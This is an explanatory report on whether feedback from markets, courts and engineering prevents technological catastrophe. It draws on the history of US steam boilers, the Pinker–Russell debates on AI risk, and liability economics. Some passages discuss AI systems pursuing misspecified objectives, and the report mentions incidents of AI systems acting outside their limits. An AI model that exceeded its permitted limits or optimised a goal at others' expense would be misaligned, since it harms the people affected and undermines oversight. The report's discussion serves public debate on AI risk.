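# Do markets, courts and engineering practice reliably prevent catastrophic technological failures?

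## The claim and the three kinds of feedback

Most technologies that were dangerous when new have grown safer with use. Car travel in the United States killed about 0.18 people per million vehicle miles in the mid-1920s and 0.026 in 1987, according to national accident statistics cited in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). The usual explanation is feedback, meaning information about a failure, or the threat of one, that leads the people responsible to change a product or practice. This feedback comes through markets, the law and engineering. Some writers, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, infer from this safety record that a technological catastrophe is unlikely.

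The claim that these channels reliably prevent catastrophic failures has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that feedback lowers a technology's rate of accidents and disasters over time. The strong form is that feedback corrects dangerous technologies before their first catastrophe. Much of the dispute comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for the other. A falling death rate supports the weak claim, but the rate can fall for decades while the worst disaster the technology could cause remains just as likely. One terrible explosion does not refute the weak claim, which allows for such explosions as long as they become rarer.

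In this report, an accident harms a few people, a disaster kills hundreds or thousands, and a catastrophe kills millions or does damage society cannot repair. Authors use these words differently. Frank Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper of about 1916 on insurance rates, listed as catastrophes a factory explosion that killed 58 people and another explosion for which he gave only a property loss of about $125,000. He was concerned with what a single event could cost an insurer.

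### How a failure becomes a correction

A market corrects a product when its failures cost the producer money. Customers who hear of a failure buy from a competitor or stop buying. Shareholders who expect lost sales and damages sell their shares, and the lower share price hurts managers whose pay and jobs depend on it. Insurers raise the premium after a claim, or refuse cover until the owner repairs the defect. This works only if people can see the harm, trace it to a particular producer and take their money elsewhere, and if the producer can make the change they want. The pressure is weakest for externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than a product's producer and user and are not included in its price. If a factory boiler explodes and burns down the house next door, the neighbour can't respond by buying elsewhere, because they were never a customer.

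But the neighbour can sue. To win a liability claim, a person typically has to show that the defendant's negligence caused an injury. If the court awards damages, other producers have a reason to take precautions to avoid the same judgment. The threat works only against someone who can pay, and it weakens when the cause is in doubt. Regulation can begin before anyone is hurt. A legislature or agency writes a rule, an inspector checks for compliance, and an operator who fails loses a licence. This requires lawmakers who have the power to act and know what to demand. With criminal penalties, the threat falls on an individual, such as a captain, who might ignore a fine on his employer.

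After a failure, engineers work out what broke and why, change the design, and test the change. In an essay on steam engines and software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), the computer scientist Nancy Leveson describes how such corrections become part of specifications, standards, codes and regulations, and calls this a very slow way to accumulate knowledge. Learning this way requires surviving evidence, enough theory to interpret it, and a way to get other firms to adopt the remedy. Engineers can also learn from a near miss, a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not because of luck or safeguards, provided somebody records it.

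All these channels need time. Investigators, juries and legislators take months or years, so the harm has to come in separate events that a society can survive, far enough apart for somebody to act. The same problem arises inside a single machine if it is tightly coupled, meaning it has little slack, because a failure then spreads before anyone can step in.

### Steamboats and the Acts of 1838 and 1852

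The history of the American steam boiler shows each kind of feedback working, and how long each can fail. James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run. Their first widespread use was on steamboats. The Commissioner of Patents later counted 233 steamboat explosions and 2,562 deaths in the United States between 1816 and 1848. The historian Louis Hunter put the deaths in those years at about 3,270.

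Engineers responded early with safety valves and with lead plugs meant to melt when a boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson says this was because nobody properly understood what happened inside a boiler, and because designers had assumed operators would be careful, when real crews had little training and an economic incentive to override the safety devices. When a boiler burst, critics mostly blamed the owners and operators and rarely the engineer who had designed it, so designers often didn't learn from the failures.

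Most explosions happened at or near a dock. One cause was the pumps that fed water to the boilers. They ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the crew kept the fires going to save time. The water level fell, and the fire heated bare metal until it weakened. Rivermen knew that low water and explosions went together, but they did not know why. According to a popular theory, water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded.

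In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis, killing about 60 people. The federal government then paid the Franklin Institute of Philadelphia to study boilers, in what historians regard as its first grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's team ran experiments, which included bursting test boilers in a quarry, and disproved the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions. The report appeared in the Institute's own journal and in a separate printing of 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. The findings began to spread more widely only in 1849, more than a decade later, when the Patent Office included long abstracts in a report with a printing of 10,000.

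The law changed even more slowly. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, calls these laws virtually ineffective because they covered only travel within one state. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper on the episode, attributes Congress's hesitation to opposition from steamboat owners, disagreement about causes, and doubt about Congress's constitutional power. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* that July.

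On paper the Act used nearly every legal instrument available. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a civil suit, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But the inspector's only income was a $5 fee from the owner whose boiler he was inspecting, and the Act gave him no criteria for judging it. Langlois and colleagues describe the resulting inspections as often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. The Act also required masters to open the safety valve at a stop, to keep the steam pressure down, but it had no provision about feed water.

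Congress tried again on August 30, 1852, with an *Act to Amend* the earlier law. The new Act covered only passenger steamers. Official inspectors now had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which exposes a weak boiler without using steam. The Act capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new high-pressure boiler, let inspectors put a safety valve beyond the crew's reach, and required an ample supply of water "whether such vessel is in motion or not".

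Langlois and colleagues estimated what each law achieved on the western rivers, the Mississippi and its tributaries. The table below gives their rates, and the last column shows each rate multiplied by their estimate of traffic.

| Year | Person-miles travelled (millions) | Boiler deaths per million person-miles | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 0.596 | 30 |
| 1838 | 594 | 0.475 | 282 |
| 1845 | 1,031 | 0.081 | 84 |
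| 1852 | 2,036 | 0.117 | 238 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 0.004 | 10 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 0.040 | 111 |

Explosions per mile varied widely from year to year, so the economists fitted a trend to the whole series and tested whether either law shifted it. The 1838 Act had no measurable effect. In the eight years after the 1852 Act, explosions per mile averaged a little more than a third of what the earlier trend would have produced. Other changes may explain some of that drop. In the years just before 1852, steamboats were adopting separate pumps that fed the boilers even at the dock, and the economists concede that their test cannot exclude causes besides the law.

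Their other finding, which matters more for the weak claim, is that travel was already becoming safer per mile before any effective regulation. They credit many small improvements by mechanics and boat builders, and a shift towards fewer owners per boat, which gave owners more reason to train and watch their crews. Between 1825 and 1852 the death rate fell by four-fifths, but traffic grew about fortyfold, so the number of deaths in a year rose eightfold. On the same figures, there were about 150 explosions and 1,560 deaths on the western rivers alone from 1839 to 1852, the fourteen years between the law that failed and the law that worked.

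The worst explosion came in April 1865, thirteen years after the effective law of 1852, when three boilers burst on the *Sultana* near Memphis and killed more than 1,500 of the roughly 2,200 people on board. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports that nobody ever determined the cause and that a country busy with reconstruction had little interest in a full investigation. Even this disaster was well short of a catastrophe. No boiler could kill a million people, so the country could survive hundreds of explosions and learn from them. The history of boilers can therefore support the weak claim but cannot test the strong one.

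### Boilers on land

The 1852 Act did not apply to factories. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* complained that boilers on land outnumbered those on water by hundreds to one and had almost no supervision. A market institution began to provide that supervision. After a bad explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester, England, had formed an association to inspect boilers, and in 1859 another English company added insurance to inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866. According to Munich Re's account of the firm, its founders saw the policy mainly as an incentive to inspect and a guarantee of the inspection's quality.

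Insurance fixes the problem with the $5 inspector of 1838, because an insurer that passes a bad boiler pays for the explosion. In the early years, a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40 a year. By Fitch's time, insurers spent about half of all premium income on inspection. In the ten years to 1915, inspectors found 1,685,920 defects, about 184,000 of them dangerous. Many of those were useful near misses, because an inspector found the cracked plate or jammed valve, recorded it, and could withhold cover until the owner dealt with it.

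But insurance was voluntary, and explosions continued. Hartford's records for 1880, which Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* printed the following March, show that 170 boilers exploded, killing 259 people and injuring 555. ASME puts the number of explosions at 159 that year and over 2,000 for the 1880s.

With about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890, that is very roughly one explosion a year for every 500 boilers. This is a base rate, which measures how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. It depends on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. British boilers would give a much more reassuring figure than American ones, since explosions killed 14 people in Britain in 1905 and 383 in the United States. Leveson attributes the British figure to standards enforced there since the later nineteenth century. Fitch, comparing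 the two countries, blamed American haste and rapid industrial growth. Neither gives the number of boilers in each country, so the gap in risk per boiler is uncertain.

The American dead of 1905 included 58 people killed at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. On March 20 the factory's engineer brought an old reserve boiler into service. He distrusted it and used it sparingly, according to the fall 2005 *Bulletin* of the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. The boiler exploded and tore through the four-storey wooden building, and a broken gas line fed the fire. Some of the dead were in neighbouring buildings. Only the engineer knew the danger, and he could cite no rule that would have taken the boiler out of use.

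This time the response came from both engineering and law. Massachusetts created a Board of Boiler Rules after two years of legislative work, and in 1914 ASME produced the first edition of its Boiler Code, which set construction rules and allowable pressures for stationary boilers. Some manufacturers objected to any limit on pressure, and one Philadelphia engineer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. States gradually gave such rules the force of law. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* gives 127 deaths from boilers and pressure vessels in North America for the ten years from 1992, just under 13 a year.

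South Carolina was the last state without a boiler law. Its legislators introduced twenty bills over thirty years. Commercial users opposed them, and supporters had no state accident statistics to cite because no law required anyone to collect them. The twentieth bill became law in May 2005, seven weeks after an explosion in Columbia killed Tommy Jarvis, a boiler operator whose family had pressed the legislature and the governor to approve it.

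## The argument from the safety record, and Pinker's critics

Writers who expect AI to turn out safe often begin with technologies like the boiler, which killed people for decades before engineers and lawmakers brought it under control. They treat such technologies as a reference class, take a base rate from it and apply that rate to AI. In steps, the argument is:

1. Technologies that once killed many people have become far safer, and none has caused a catastrophe.
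2. Feedback made them safer. People built them gradually, tested them, and changed them when they failed.
3. Feedback that reduces accidents also prevents catastrophes.
4. People are developing AI in the same way as those earlier technologies.
5. Therefore AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Defenders seldom state premise 3, but the conclusion depends on it. Without it, the record supports only the weak claim.

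### Pinker's version

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker begins with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who extended his work on feedback in machines to societies. Wiener held that laws, customs and institutions can carry information about people's welfare back to those who govern. Pinker argues that an open society with such channels can adapt a new technology to human purposes, and that prophets of technological doom overlook them. One of his examples is the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who in 1976 told Pinker's graduate class not to work on speech recognition, saying its only conceivable use was government surveillance.

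Pinker considers AI a technology like any other, which engineers develop incrementally, design to meet several conditions at once, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. Around 1900, he writes, Western societies tolerated shocking rates of death and injury in factories, homes and transport. As people came to value life more, governments and engineers used accident statistics to write regulations and change designs. Death rates in all three areas have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Pinker therefore finds it absurd to think that engineers will suddenly hand control of the world to untested machines. He adds that such scenarios are self-refuting, because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.

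In this passage Pinker credits governments and engineers, but not customers, insurers or courts. His argument therefore does little to support the idea that markets alone would make AI safe.

Pinker also argues from failed predictions. In a newspaper essay he adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he recalls predictions of mass starvation and of exhausted resources. Better farming and smaller families prevented the starvation. Prices helped prevent the exhaustion, because people conserve a resource or find a substitute when scarcity makes it expensive. His main example is the Y2K bug. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many people feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail everywhere at once. Organisations spent about $100 billion on repairs, but Pinker says that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems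 either. He grants that some warnings are true, but he regards the fear of annihilation by AI as a new Y2K bug.

False alarms can also do harm. Pinker blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq on fears of Iraqi nuclear weapons. He worries that exotic scenarios draw attention away from climate change and nuclear war, and that people who believe humanity is doomed will stop trying to help it. His strongest example is nuclear power, which he thinks could have done much to limit climate change if fear had not held it back. These harms matter in deciding how much precaution is worthwhile, but they do not make a catastrophe less likely, so they can't replace any of the argument's premises.

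### LeCun, Andreessen and survivorship bias

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, puts more weight on engineering. In a social media post in May 2024, he compared planning now for the control of superhuman AI to planning in 1925 for the safety of aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans. He argued that nobody could have made long-haul jets safe before the turbojet was invented, and that decades of careful refinement made them safe afterwards. This describes premise 2 well. But aviation engineers could learn this way because a crash destroyed only one aircraft, and investigators and the industry survived to learn from the wreckage. LeCun's comparison assumes that failures of advanced AI will also be limited enough for people to learn from them.

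In a public debate on AI risk in 2023, LeCun listed mistaken fears about earlier technologies: Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and people once believed that passengers couldn't breathe on a train at 50 kilometres an hour. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar argument that year in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He traces the fear of AI to the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Andreessen concedes that fire can burn down cities, but says it was also the foundation of civilisation. He thinks the myth leads people to ignore "the far greater upside of most – all? – new technologies".

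Both men can be accused of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter. Their examples are technologies whose dangers people overestimated, so the warnings look foolish. Airships aren't on the list because people who thought them too dangerous for mass transport were right, and the food additives that turned out to cause cancer are missing too. If someone picks only technologies that turned out well, premise 1 is true because of how the examples were chosen, and it has no bearing on a technology whose outcome is still unknown.

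The objection defeats the lists, but it does much less damage to Pinker's death rates, because those rates cover whole areas of life and so include deaths from bad products as well as good ones. The airship even helps him in one respect, because passengers abandoned it after a series of disasters, which is an example of market feedback. A defender can put every dangerous technology back into the sample and keep the weak claim. But the airship can't support premise 3. People were able to give it up after its failures because each one killed dozens of people, not millions.

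### The debate with Stuart Russell

Pinker defended his position against Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, in the Future of Life Institute's June 2020 podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI*. Their views were closer than the title suggests. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict the technology or work out how to make it safe.

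Russell disagreed about where safety comes from. Nuclear engineers make a reactor safer by asking how the design could fail, for instance what would happen if its molten sodium coolant met the water on the turbine side. An engineer who asks this isn't against electricity. Russell thought a culture of safety consists of people who point out such failure modes, and that researchers who warn about AI are doing that job. He compared the alternative to the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening.

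Pinker agreed that engineers should anticipate failures and test their systems. He objected to the particular failures under discussion, such as an AI that floods a town to regulate the water behind a dam, or one that gives people tumours to find a cure for cancer. He said that no competent person would build such a thing, and that a system that pursued one goal at any cost would be unintelligent. Russell replied that the examples illustrate a general problem. However many goals designers specify, together they amount to one ranking of possible futures, and the designers will leave out something people care about but nobody would think to list, such as the colour of the sky. A powerful optimiser will tend to push whatever they left out to an extreme if doing so improves its score on the rest.

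Russell's point about failure modes defeats one common use of the argument, which is to dismiss people who name dangers. If such people are part of the feedback that made earlier technologies safe, the safety record is no reason to dismiss them. Russell's point does not refute premise 2, but it makes premise 4 depend on whether AI developers listen. Pinker's confidence that nobody would do anything so foolish is also weaker evidence than it seems, because boiler designers were just as confident about steamboat crews and were wrong.

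Pinker relied heavily on testing, so Russell brought up Intel's Pentium chip. Intel had tested the chip on billions of arithmetic examples and still missed a circuit fault that produced some wrong answers. (Russell called it a multiplication fault, but the error was in division.) Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, would have found the fault. Checking an AI system is much harder. Engineers would need to know how the program and the world will affect each other, and Russell doubted that any test could simulate enough of the world to give much confidence.

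Pinker answered that the same complexity limits the AI. If nobody can predict how people will react to a system, then the system can't predict it either, and it has to learn through experiments that take time. This is a good reply to the idea of an all-knowing machine that defeats every attempt to stop it. But it doesn't show that testing is enough, because a system can do damage that its tests missed without being able to foresee everything around it. Still, the chip makers' response to the Pentium fault, which only produced a few wrong digits, fits premise 2. Russell himself said that the fault was part of the reason hardware designers became more willing to use formal verification.

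Russell's other example was social media. LeCun had told him that only someone extremely stupid would put a wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, which means choosing what to show users by what they are likely to click on. LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the wrong objective. He took the change as evidence that companies correct their mistakes, while Russell's point was that the company had already deployed the wrong objective worldwide. Both are right, and the episode supports the weak claim but counts against the strong one.

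### Chernobyl, Fukushima and fossil fuels

Both men used nuclear power as an example. Russell argued that the industry had called itself perfectly safe and then had accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The Japanese industry was sophisticated and concerned with safety, so Fukushima could not be blamed on corruption and poor technology, as Chernobyl could. Russell understood why voters in Germany or Italy might conclude that safe nuclear power was possible in theory but beyond human ability in practice.

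Pinker thought the reaction to nuclear accidents had done more harm than the accidents themselves. He said that Three Mile Island killed no one, that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation, and that even Chernobyl killed only a fraction of the number who die every day from burning fossil fuels. He wanted other countries to build reactors as France did. Russell also valued France's cheap nuclear electricity, but he blamed the loss of nuclear power's benefits on people who had paid too little attention to its risks.

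These positions are compatible. Fukushima is evidence against premise 3, since skilled engineers who cared about safety did not prevent the failure they most needed to prevent. Neither accident was a catastrophe in this report's sense, so they weaken the premise without refuting it. Pinker's comparison of deaths concerns a different problem, that feedback can overcorrect. If voters reject nuclear power after an accident and coal replaces it, more people may die.

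Russell has a better case with fossil fuels. He borrowed the inventor Danny Hillis's idea of viewing the fossil fuel industry as if it were an AI system with a badly chosen objective, pursuing profit without regard to anything else. Russell said that people warned about the danger a hundred years ago and lost. Pinker offered what he called a simpler explanation: consumers want energy, coal and oil supply it most easily, and nobody who burns them pays for the harm to everyone else.

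Pinker's explanation is more persuasive as economics, but it weakens his argument because it describes an externality large enough to leave the market with little reason to correct the product for a century. In his newspaper essay, he lists climate change and nuclear war as real threats that are nowhere near being solved. A fair reference class for AI would include the technologies behind both. If it does, premise 1 is only the claim that these technologies haven't caused a catastrophe yet.

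### Torres on the "Existential Threats" chapter

The longest attack on Pinker's case came from Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres and writes about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of civilisation. In 2019 Torres went through part of the "Existential Threats" chapter of *Enlightenment Now* almost sentence by sentence. Some of the complaints concern scholarship. Pinker had quoted the political economist Eric Zencey on the appeal of apocalyptic thinking. When Torres wrote to Zencey, he replied that the quotation was accurate but out of context. Torres also objected to Pinker's division of the field into optimists and pessimists, since many of the people most worried about extinction are enthusiastic about technology.

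Pinker answered in a letter that a colleague published online. He said he had quoted Zencey for an apt phrase and had never claimed that Zencey thought the fears groundless. He dismissed most of the other complaints as pedantry and suggested that Torres, who was building a career on warnings about AI, had a personal stake. Neither the quotations nor anyone's motives affect whether the argument's premises are true.

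Y2K does matter, because it is Pinker's main example of a false alarm. Torres checked the source Pinker cited, a short *New York Times* article with a video, and found that it treated some of the concerns as legitimate. The video's narrator says the United States Senate found that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30 percent. If the Senate was right, people heeded the Y2K warning in time. Pinker's evidence from countries that made no preparations still counts against the Senate's conclusion, and the case remains in dispute. But Torres has found a real weakness in arguments from failed prophecy. When people act on a warning and nothing happens, the outcome looks the same as a false alarm, so anyone counting false alarms has to find out what people did in response to each warning.

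Torres also argues that humanity has no record of surviving risks such as engineered pandemics or machines that outperform people at every mental task. This challenges premise 3, because no number of deaths in factories and cars can show how a society copes with a failure on that scale. The clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be left to record an extinction.

Pinker has no good answer to this in his letter. He called the threat from AI completely hypothetical and said that most AI researchers dismissed it. He also accused Russell and others of imagining a technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that it needs them. He wrote that engineers already supply safeguards, and that even his food processor has a safety guard. But manufacturers fit such a guard because they know how a blade injures people. Pinker would need to show that AI developers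 will know how their own systems can cause harm before serious harm occurs, and the food processor example does not show this.

### Reference classes and uncertainty

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has attacked the choice of reference class. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), he describes the mistake of concluding that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict how it will go. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had compared AI to fire and the printing press and argued that nobody could have foreseen their effects either. Alexander asks the reader to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would take their uncertainty about what to expect as a reason to relax.

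Alexander then considers whether a base rate could save the argument. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times, he says, a more intelligent human-like species has arisen from an earlier one and wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. He calls trading such figures "reference class tennis". Choosing between the two reference classes requires an argument about what AI is like, which is the question the base rate was supposed to settle.

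This objection succeeds against anyone who takes premise 4 for granted, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Alexander's rival class also has serious problems. A population that evolves into another hasn't been killed by it. Pinker would add that natural selection made those species compete, and that engineers need not design a machine to want to dominate. He does give reasons for premise 4 in his account of how engineers work, so he doesn't commit the fallacy in its simple form.

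In the newspaper essay, Pinker argues that when experts put a probability on a very rare event in a complex system, the figure only reflects their confidence. That may be true, but it applies just as much to the opinion that the risk from AI is tiny. In a later interview, Quillette's *There’s Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History* (2023), he objects to scenarios that extend far into the future, because if ten things can happen tomorrow, and each can lead to ten more, and so on, nobody should have much confidence in any one path.

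The arithmetic is correct for a single path. Three steps give a thousand paths, and if all are equally likely, each has a one in a thousand chance. But if 200 of the thousand end in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is one in five. Alexander makes a similar criticism of Cowen, that listing dozens of things the aliens might want doesn't make them any less likely to attack. Pinker's point works against someone who is sure of a particular story about paperclips. It can't establish a low total risk unless he also shows that few of the paths end in catastrophe.

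### Pinker's position since 2023

Pinker remained dismissive of fears about AI in 2023. *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, a post that year on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes him calling discussions of the AI threat "unmoored" from fields including the history of technology. In the *Quillette* interview, he said that people who fear AI fail to multiply the improbabilities in their scenarios, and he called it a fantasy that a system could improve itself too fast for anyone to control. But he also admitted that large language models had learned grammar from examples alone, which he would have guessed was unlikely.

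The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and published an open letter instead. Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, reviews Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus noted that language models failed at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 did the sum easily. Pinker is right that forecasters of doom have often been wrong, but so have people, including him, who forecast that AI would stop improving. Their poor records are a reason to doubt both groups.

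Pinker has conceded part of this. According to a Chinese news report on his letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* (2026), he acknowledges that he underestimated how capable language models would become and failed to foresee how reckless AI companies would be in releasing their products. He still thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction, which Alexander put at 20 percent that June. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that act without adequate constraints. He recommends careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

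Pinker's admission about recklessness damages his argument more than his admission about language models. In 2019 he described AI as a technology that engineers test before they use it, and premise 4 depends on that description. If companies release products recklessly, the description is at best incomplete. Pinker now holds that AI can be safe if people provide the oversight. This view is reasonable, but it is weaker than his original inference, and Russell could agree with most of it.

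The Korea Times' October 2026 editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* makes the more confident version of the argument, using recent evidence. It attributes the latest incidents of AI systems acting outside their limits mainly to flaws in oversight and engineering, and says companies can reduce such flaws with known practices, including isolated test environments and continuous monitoring. This is somewhat reassuring, because engineers can more easily correct a failure they understand. But low water in steamboat boilers was also an ordinary fault, and Congress did not address it until 1852.

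## Economic theory: when profit and liability make producers careful

Even when engineers know how to fix a fault, the producer has to think the repair is worth paying for, and that depends largely on whom the fault hurts. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has argued that an unsafe technology can hardly make the world much worse if its failures mainly hurt its own users. In his example, people fly only if the trip is worth the risk of dying in a crash, so on average flying leaves them better off even though some of them die.

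In symbols, let *b* be the benefit a user gets from the technology, *u* the loss the user expects to suffer from its failures, and *e* the loss everyone else expects to suffer, which is the externality. People adopt the technology if *b* is greater than *u*. It does harm on balance if *b* is less than *u* + *e*. The danger therefore lies where

*u* < *b* < *u* + *e*.

Suppose a machine is worth $100 a year to its owner, and its failures cost the owner $60 a year on average and the neighbours $70. The owner runs it, and society loses $30 a year. The net loss is always smaller than the cost to the neighbours, because the owner's benefit more than covers the owner's own cost. So if outsiders bear little of the risk, the technology can do little net harm.

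This reasoning assumes that users know the risk they are taking. In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Steven Shavell (2005) compares what happens when they do and when they don't. If buyers of water heaters can see how likely each brand is to burst, they add the expected damage to the price and choose the brand with the lowest total. A manufacturer that saves a dollar on safety but adds two dollars of expected damage loses customers, even if no court intervenes. But if buyers know only the average risk, a careful firm can't charge more than a careless one, so in Shavell's model no firm spends anything on safety. Steamboat passengers were in roughly this position, because they could not tell from the deck how safe a boiler was. If buyers also underestimate the average risk, they buy too much of the product, which can then do more harm than good even if it endangers nobody else.

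When a technology can cause a catastrophe, the expected loss to others, *e*, can be enormous while the user's own expected loss, *u*, stays small. Suppose a machine has a one in 100,000 chance each year of killing its user and a million other people, and value each life at $10 million. The user's expected loss is $100 a year, and everyone else's is $100 million. A user who gains $200 a year from the machine has a selfish reason to run it, even though it might kill them.

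### Rivalry and the ability to fix mistakes

Garfinkel worries more about technologies that do great harm when they work properly than about technologies that fail. He argues that the more unsafe a technology is, the less reason anyone has to develop or use it. He also thinks most of the danger to outsiders is an engineering problem that everyone has some incentive to solve. He therefore expects such dangers to fade, unless people lose the ability to modify the technology early on, for example through human extinction.

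This is a good argument for the weak claim, since it explains why producers would keep improving a dangerous product even when some of its victims are strangers. It can't establish the strong claim, because Garfinkel makes an exception for a first catastrophe that nobody survives to correct.

One reply to him was that a company or country may accept a danger it would otherwise refuse in order to get ahead of a rival. American officials, for example, kept bombers with nuclear weapons in the air, knowing that some might crash. Another part of the reply was that engineering may not be the main remedy, because maintenance, checklists and an organisation's culture matter too.

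Rivalry also makes *b* a poor measure of what society gains. If a weapon is valuable mainly because the other side lacks it, each side has a reason to build one. Once both have it, neither has an advantage, but everybody still faces the risk.

Garfinkel agreed that competition can have this effect, but argued that it does so only if the technology is valuable to each user, fairly safe for that user, dangerous to others and slow to become safer. He thinks weapons of mass destruction are unusual in meeting all these conditions. A government may accept high risks for a weapon that deters invasion. The danger is also hard to reduce, because much of it comes from people's decisions, and a weapon that is ready for quick use is easier to use by mistake. He finds it easiest to see how AI accidents could make the world permanently worse if AI systems resemble such weapons, and much harder if AI spreads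 gradually through ordinary uses.

Garfinkel's conditions are a useful test, but technologies other than weapons could also meet them. His example of a danger to non-users is a virus that escapes from a laboratory, which may keep it for medical research. The scientists gain from the work and can protect themselves better than the public can.

### Which safety markets supply

Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) describes the feedback between customers and manufacturers as a safety loop. His best example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet. Three Comets crashed in the first year, the aircraft never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. Nielsen thinks the loop works best when the danger to the customer is immediate and spectacular, and that it is weaker for cars, where the public tolerates far more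 deaths.

Profit and liability work poorly as incentives for care when the harm falls on third parties or on something everyone shares, such as the atmosphere. They also work poorly when the harm takes decades to appear, is hard to see or measure, or is spread thinly over a large population. Economists sometimes call all of these externalities, which Nielsen rightly considers far too simple. A slow poison that harms only its buyer is not an externality, but the buyer may never connect the illness with the product.

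Early refrigerators used ammonia, a poisonous gas that could leak. Manufacturers replaced it with CFCs, which were much safer in a kitchen, and Nielsen counts the change as a success for the market. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, so in the symbols above, the change cut *u* and raised *e*. The market failed to correct this second harm. Customers had little reason to pay extra for a refrigerator that spared the ozone layer, since one household's choice made almost no difference and everyone else would share the benefit. Nielsen says societies have mostly had to deal with such problems outside the market, through institutions built for the purpose.

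He admits that he doesn't know how to reconcile the long decline in murder, disease and malnutrition with his expectation that more powerful technologies will bring greater dangers. The two may be compatible, because a society can get steadily better at preventing harms that people notice and can act on while making little progress on the rest.

### How liability changes a producer's choice

The law can make a producer pay for harm to outsiders. Under strict liability, a producer pays for any harm it causes. Under the negligence rule, which is more common, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires.

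In Shavell's basic model, a producer spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident does harm *H*, society wants the lowest possible total of

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*.

Under strict liability, the producer pays for both precautions and accidents, so the cheapest choice for the producer is also the best for society. Under negligence, a producer that meets the standard of care pays nothing for accidents. If the court has set the standard correctly, meeting it is cheaper than falling short and paying damages. The two rules differ in how much of the product people buy. Some accidents happen despite proper care, and under negligence the victims bear those losses. The product's price doesn't include these losses, so people buy too much of it.

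These results assume that the producer expects to pay for all the harm it is responsible for. In practice, its expected payment is

*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*),

where *p* is the probability of harm, *q* is the chance that a court then holds the producer liable, *H* is the size of the harm, and *A* is the value of the producer's assets. The term min(*H*, *A*) means whichever of the two is smaller. Society's expected loss is simply *p* × *H*. The payment equals the loss only if *q* is 1 and *A* is at least as large as *H*.

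Economists long treated a low *q* and a low *A* as one problem. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating defendants who can't be found (low *q*) from those who can't pay (low *A*). A remedy for one problem may do nothing to solve the other.

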